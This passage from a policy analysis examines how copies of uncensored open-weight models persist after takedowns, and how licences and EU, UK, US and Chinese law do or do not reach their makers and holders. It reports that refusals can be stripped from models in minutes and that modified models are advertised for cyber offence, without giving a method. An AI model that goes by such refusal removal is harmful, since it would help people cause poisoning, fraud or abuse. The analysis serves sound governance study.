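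Even if that summary is accurate, the notice can have reached only a small part of the tool's output. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Weidmann puts the total at more than 3,500 models with 13 million downloads. 10a Labs found that people who use the tool publish an average of 4.6 models each, so that would be around 750 accounts. Deleted versions are also easy to replace. The article's reporters used the tool to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

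### Hubs that removed other people's models

Triangle104, the second-largest repackager of uncensored models, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed copies some time after 10a Labs finished collecting data in early March 2026. 10a Labs doesn't say when this happened or whether the owner or the hub was responsible. It writes that the 936 persist as downstream copies, but it gives no count of copies found after the removal, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one for popular models.

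The effect on supply was small. Without Triangle104, the other repackagers still provide 7,228 copies, or 2.1 per original, down from 2.4.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed Audnai's version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which Audnai had advertised for offensive cyber operations. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), which relays a report by the publication Transformer, Audnai's other models stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 version that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face seems to have acted on the advertised purpose rather than on what the model would do. If so, a maker could avoid removal by writing a blander description.

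Hugging Face was quicker with malware. On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model pages and found five that carried malicious code. Two of the five, both advertised as uncensored, hid a program that gives an attacker control of the user's computer. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the hub had removed all five by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. These files should have been easy to take down, since nobody had a reason to defend or preserve them. Yet Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that one copy was still available through Ollama's registry on 28 November.

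The attackers first uploaded harmless settings, waited for people to download the models, and then changed the settings file on the hub. The change reached everyone who updated. An honest developer could send a repair the same way to holders whose programs fetch the latest version, but it would not reach the student, who runs her copy of Heron offline.

### The chance that one copy survives

Suppose someone tries to remove every public copy of a model, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all n copies disappear is qⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is

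1 − qⁿ.

In 10a Labs' data, the average uncensored original has 2.4 repackaged copies, so there are 3.4 pages to remove, including the original's own. Originals from huihui-ai average 9.4 copies, or 10.4 pages, and Venice.ai's commissioned model has 74 pages. The results are approximate because some of these figures are averages.

| Pages to remove | q = 50% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
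| 1 (an original that nobody repackaged) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3.4 (the average) | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| 10.4 (huihui-ai's average) | 99.9% | 67% | 10% |
| 74 (Venice.ai's model) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 52% |

If the original is gone and only repackaged copies remain, the chance of removing them all at q = 90% is 22% for the average model and 63% for one of huihui-ai's. A 95% chance of removing all 10.4 pages would require a 99.5% success rate on each page, and few complaint systems are that reliable. A repackager could also recreate the other versions from a single remaining copy.

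The table covers only public pages. For a file on a private disk, q is close to zero.

### One decision for many copies

The formula applies only if each removal is independent, but GitHub made a single decision about 403 repositories in the llama-dl case. If it had judged each one separately, with a 90% chance of removal each time, the chance of removing all 403 would have been less than one in a billion billion.

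If a hub has a 90% chance of removing every matching file at once, a version has a 10% chance of surviving there, whether the hub holds three copies or 74. The chance that it survives somewhere depends on how many hosts decide independently. With two hosts, each 90% likely to act, that chance is 19%, and with five it is 41%. One host that never removes anything raises it to 100%, and a BitTorrent link can serve as such a host for as long as anyone shares the file. Lin and colleagues found a third of Hugging Face's uncensored models on at least one other site.

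Removing all the copies at once also depends on finding them. GitHub could do this because it records every fork automatically, whereas Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to name a model's parent. A hub can easily recognise an identical file by a short fingerprint computed from its contents, but quantization changes the file and therefore its fingerprint.

Comparing weights would avoid this problem. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs 100 to 300 megabytes per model, and Malspark counted 226,310 pages in GGUF, the format for home computers, with 2.56 petabytes of files. Sampling all those pages would mean reading 23 to 68 terabytes, or 1% to 3% of the total, which is feasible for a hub that already stores the files. The harder problem is that removing refusals may change the weights only slightly, so a loose comparison could flag ordinary copies of Heron along with the uncensored ones.

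Bulk removal can also take down copies that should stay up. In *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub told copyright owners to report each fork individually because forks can differ significantly from the original. It made an exception for llama-dl because the network had more than 100 repositories and Meta's agent had claimed that most of them infringed. The same caution applies to model derivatives, since someone may have fixed a fault in Heron by fine-tuning it.

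A removal is not always final. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user can contest a copyright takedown, and GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. News of a removal can also prompt people to upload more copies. The Stable Diffusion copies appeared because the original page was gone.

### How old versions fall out of use

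Most models become rare because people move to newer ones. How fast this happens depends on the measure. The table gives each quantity's halving time, assuming it fell at a steady rate between two dates. The first two rows use figures from Lambert and Brand, and the others use the two copies of the Stable Diffusion page.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 75.6% (June 2025) | 31.1% (January 2026) | 5.5 months |
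| Llama's share of new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) | 9 months |
| Downloads of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 copy | 3.77 million (April 2025) | 2.36 million (November 2025) | 10 months |
| Downloads of its version for filling in parts of images | 3.31 million (April 2025) | 476,000 (November 2025) | 2.5 months |

Two dates give only weak evidence of a trend. A family's share can also fall while its downloads rise. Total downloads in Lambert and Brand's data rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a family whose share halved over that year would still have tripled its downloads. At the rate in the table, the Stable Diffusion copy would take almost four more years to fall below 100,000 downloads.

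Some models also lose popularity much faster than others, so a developer can't count on people to stop downloading a model, especially a good one. Lambert and Brand measure popularity by dividing a model's total downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, scored 4.16 a week after release but only 0.78 after 90 days. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months.

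There is little evidence on old uncensored models. In April 2025, Hugging Face showed about 2,090 downloads for WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, whose page had last changed in January 2024, compared with millions for popular models. Without an earlier figure, it is impossible to say how far its downloads had fallen.

Some old models stay in use. 10a Labs found hacking tools that use Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, an uncensored version of a Mistral model from 2023. People can go on using an old version long after better ones appear if a registry such as Ollama's makes it easy to download.

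People who remove refusals also move on to new models. In 10a Labs' data, Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uncensored pages in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, as Alibaba's Qwen became a favourite starting point. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. An uncensored Llama from 2024 may well disappear from use, but an uncensored version of a more capable model will usually have replaced it.

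Replacement can therefore remove a fault found only in one version, such as a mistake in Heron's training data. It does much less about a trait that holders add again to every new model. Alder's most effective way to withdraw Heron might be to publish a better version, which most users would switch to voluntarily. The better version would also be more useful to someone who removed its refusals.

### What Alder could still do

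The withdrawals have a poor record of making the withdrawn versions rare. The malware files probably became rare, because they had existed for only a few days and nobody wanted them. Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 clearly didn't make it rare. There are no good figures on how widely people used WizardLM-2 after Microsoft deleted it, but copies appeared within hours.

Withdrawal works best on people who take whatever is easiest to find, and on programs that fetch a model from a fixed address. They make up a large part of any popular model's users, so Alder could still reduce Heron's reach considerably if it persuaded Hugging Face, Ollama and the main hosting companies to stop offering it. That would not stop people who keep looking or already have the file.

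Deleting the page can also remove the developer's last means of reaching users. When aki0327 followed the old Stable Diffusion link, they found only an error message, and a stranger then pointed them to the copy. Alder would do better to delete Heron's files but keep the page, with a notice that describes the fault and links to the repaired version. Some people would ignore the notice, but others would learn of the fault before looking for another copy.

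## Establishing who answers for a copy

Suppose the student never sees Alder's notice, and her flatmate uses instructions from her copy of Heron to poison someone. He has committed a crime wherever he lives. It is much less clear whether anyone who helped the copy reach him must also answer for it. An authority can hold such a person responsible only if it can find them and has something it can make them do.

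### What the licences forbid

A developer's licence sets the terms for using and copying a model. OpenAI released its two open-weight models under Apache 2.0, Alibaba did the same with most of its Qwen models, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both are ordinary software licences that require anyone who passes the model on to keep the copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Neither limits what anyone may use the model for, and both disclaim liability for the results.

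Other developers write their own terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 forbids uses including fraud, illegal weapons and the exploitation of children. Anyone who publishes a derivative must pass the licence on and begin the new model's name with "Llama". If a holder breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the holder must delete the model. Google reserves the right in its Gemma 3 terms to restrict use remotely, but it has no connection to a copy that runs offline.

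Suppose Alder had chosen a licence like Meta's. The translator would have accepted it when she downloaded Heron, but the hobbyist might have read only the translator's page, and the student got a file with no licence attached. As a contract, the licence would bind only people who agreed to it. Copyright would bind the others too, but lawyers dispute whether it protects weights, because a computer calculates them and copyright generally requires a human author. Many derivatives also carry looser licences than their parents, so the terms a holder reads may not be the ones that apply.

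Most publicly known enforcement consists of requests to take pages down. Meta's notices in 2023 concerned a leak, and the one that the Heretic project reported in 2026 led the project to delete its Llama derivatives. No developer appears to have won a court judgment against someone for putting an open-weight model to a forbidden use. To bring such a case, Alder would have to find the flatmate, whom the police would be looking for anyway, show that the licence bound him, and prove a loss of its own, although the person he poisoned suffered the real loss.

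A maker who wants to avoid even a takedown notice can start from a model with a permissive licence. Most uncensored versions of Qwen break no licence terms.

### What the EU asks of a model's provider

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the developer that puts it on the European market. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which models and companies this covers. They rely heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly what a model with one billion weights needs, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must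 also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Heron would probably fall between the two thresholds. Alder would have to keep its documentation of the model up to date and have a policy for respecting copyright, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. It would also have to publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free licence, with information on the model's design and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

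If another company builds Heron into a product for Europe, Alder keeps the duties for the model and the other company takes on those for the finished system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* mentions that Alder could avoid its duties by explicitly excluding the European market. Europeans could still download the file.

These duties apply directly to few models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 possibly above it. Hugging Face hosts about three million models. Many are derivatives, so the duties' reach depends largely on how the EU treats the people who make those derivatives.

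### When a modifier becomes the provider

In principle, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls this the core test. The Commission again uses compute as the practical sign of such a change. A modification meets the threshold if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

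The guidelines' annex has one method for estimating compute from the hardware and another for estimating it from the model's architecture. For the second kind of estimate, engineers often use the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

If Alder trained Heron's 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the training took 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that, the threshold for becoming a provider, is 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the translator's contracts come to 10 million tokens and her program goes through them three times. Even if training the adapter took as much compute per token as training all the weights, she used 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁷) = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. She would have had to do about 110,000 times as much training to become a provider.

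| Change to Heron | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Heron's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Editing out the refusals in ten minutes | up to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00005% |
| The translator's adapter | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0003% |
| Hostile retraining on 300 million tokens | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| The Commission's threshold | 4 × 10²³ | 33% |

The first row assumes a data-centre processor that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. The ten-minute figure comes from reporters who removed the refusals from Llama 3.3, a larger model than Heron, within that time. The third row uses the amount of text with which O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology they had filtered out. The same processor would need nearly 13 years to reach the threshold, so only an organisation with many such processors is likely to cross it. The hobbyist, who merged and compressed the model, did no training.

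Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, and the translator's compute would still be about 9,000 times lower. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

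Someone who crossed the threshold would usually have to document only the modification and the data used for it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes an exception for models with systemic risk, where the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The threshold doesn't apply to Alder's own updates. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so Heron 1.1 is legally the same model as Heron.

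Compute is a poor measure of the risk a modification adds. Editing out Heron's refusals takes about a sixth of the compute of the Swahili adapter, and it may add far more risk. A compute threshold low enough to cover the first would also cover the second. The Commission could instead judge some modifications by their effect, but accounts of the guidelines differ on how much discretion it has. Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case assessment in which crossing the threshold only creates a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which the Commission then equates with using more than a third of the compute.

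Leaving small modifiers alone makes sense because perhaps 50,000 to 400,000 accounts have published derivatives, most of them harmless, and few of the account owners could write documentation that a regulator would have time to read. But the exemption also leaves the maker of an uncensored Heron with no duties under the EU's rules for models. Even where the duties apply, there is little enforcement to judge, because the Commission gained the power to fine model providers only in August 2026.

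### European bans and compensation

Since 2 December 2026, EU bans have also applied to AI-generated intimate images made without consent and to AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The bans are in an amendment to the AI Act, which mostly governs people who supply AI systems or use them professionally. A company selling an app that "undresses" people in photographs is covered even if the app runs on an open-weight model. Someone who runs such a model at home for private purposes is largely outside the Act, and national criminal law applies instead. The bans are too recent to have an enforcement record.

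Victims may also want compensation. The EU's new directive on defective products covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. But the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sold the translator's version of Heron might therefore have to pay for harm the model caused, while the translator and the hobbyist probably wouldn't, because they gave their versions away.

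### Whether the law can reach possession

Britain has written a law that covers everyone in the chain of copying, for one kind of model. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that looks for such material online, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

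British law already covered AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Parliament extended the offences to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, and a separate offence covers possession. The lawyer Vicky Lankester explains in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that it doesn't matter whether a camera or an AI produced an image that looks like a photograph. Until 2026, however, the law had no offence aimed at the model.

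Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the definition is broad enough to cover a file of weights or a small adapter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

If someone fine-tunes an image model for this purpose, they are guilty of adapting it, a repackager who publishes a compressed version is guilty of supplying it, and anyone who keeps a copy is guilty of possessing it. If a company does any of this with a director's consent, the director is guilty too. A hub is not liable for a model that a user uploads unless it knows what the model is and fails to remove it promptly. People who possess or supply the model have a defence if they can prove that they didn't know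 what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A repackager that converts models on request without testing them might rely on that defence, unless the model's name revealed its purpose. Other defences cover police work, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can be used for this purpose, but a person who keeps the ordinary version has not adapted it. The same is true of an uncensored model that its maker intended for horror stories. Parliament also did not criminalise possessing tools that make intimate images of adults. A separate offence covers making, adapting and supplying them, as Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* describes. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), both offences apply to individuals as well as companies.

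The offence does not seem to be in force yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 takes effect only on a day that the Secretary of State chooses, and nobody can be guilty of the new offence until then. On 25 August the official copy of the Act still marked the section as prospective. According to Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026), regulations of 2 September set 26 October as the start date for the Act's first six sections, which cover antisocial behaviour. The Free Press Journal reported in October that the government had already made it illegal to adapt or distribute such models, but gave no start date.

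Another part of the same Act suggests how a possession offence works for files that people already have. On 6 November 2026, possessing certain pornographic images, including ones that show strangulation, became a crime in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act, so people had to delete images they had saved earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*. If prosecutors take the same view of models, every old copy will become illegal on the day section 72 starts. That would be the closest the law can come to a recall, because people could go to prison for keeping a file.

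Finding them is harder. A detective at West Mercia Police said it would be difficult to monitor compliance with the rules on images, and the head of her unit said officers must focus on distributors, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a Guardian report. Police in England and Wales already arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, so some illegal models would probably turn up on seized computers. Border officers are also getting the power to make someone unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains child abuse images, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

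Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has fewer ways to hold someone responsible for a copy. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), the Online Safety Act covered services such as social networks and search engines in early 2026, but even a chatbot with its own website could fall outside it. The government said it would close this gap. A model running offline on a laptop is not a service, so there is no company between the model and its user for Ofcom to regulate.

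### Rules in the United States and China

In July 2024 the Biden administration's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. It wanted officials to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. DeepSeek had not yet published R1. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open-weight releases.

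Özcan and colleagues, writing at about the same time, thought the United States might settle on a tiered policy that would encourage open release up to a certain level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. So far, though, the government's restrictions of June 2026 have applied to closed models, and its voluntary safety review apparently excludes open weights. It appears that no federal law requires permission to publish weights or makes anyone responsible for a derivative.

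Federal law covers some uses. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish their safety frameworks, whether or not they release the weights. Heron would have needed about 80 times as much compute to meet that threshold. SB 53 lets the state identify and fine the original developer, but it does not cover hobbyists who later alter the model.

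China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The company that runs a service answers for what the service generates, and must register it with the authorities if it could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover models that people develop or use without offering them to the public, so the student would have no duties under the rules. Regulators do enforce rules on services, and in 2025 China's internet regulator reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against misuse.

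The Chinese rules can still affect released weights indirectly. A developer must make its model comply to offer it as a service in China, and the published weights may contain the same restrictions. This probably explains some of R1's refusals to answer political questions, but Chinese regulators had no way to stop Perplexity from removing that behavior. Özcan and colleagues also asked whether the Chinese government might turn against open releases for strategic reasons. The government hadn't visibly done so by the summer of 2026, when Tencent and Z.AI published large models.

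### Whether existing law is enough

The flatmate example best supports relying on existing law. Poisoning someone is a crime wherever the instructions came from, and so are fraud and making child abuse images. Punishing harmful use does not affect the novelists, security testers and patients' groups who have good reasons to alter a model. It also gives the state no new power over models' political output. In this view, the police need time and skilled investigators, and a new duty on people like the translator would only discourage useful work.

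That argument works best when somebody meant to do harm and left a trace. The translator, the hobbyist and the student meant no harm and didn't know about the weakened refusals. A court might still find one of them negligent, but the hobbyist in Brazil may be known only by a username, and the student has little money. Alder could point out that its own version still refused. If the same fault had appeared in a model that Alder ran as a service, customers and regulators would have known to contact Alder.

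Özcan and colleagues see a gap earlier in the process, in the decision to publish. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, scored higher on general benchmarks reported that July. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is loose because general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. But they are right that one company may publish a model that another considers too dangerous to publish, and that no common standard prevents this.

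How serious these gaps are depends on the harm. Prosecution can deter fraudsters and people who collect abuse images, because most of them fear being caught. It does little about a weapon that kills thousands, so only duties before release would help much against that danger, and these would fall on developers, the easiest parties to identify. For accidental faults, Hugging Face and the few largest repackagers could test popular derivatives with a standard set of unsafe requests and show the results next to the download button. None of the European, British, American or Chinese rules described here requires this.
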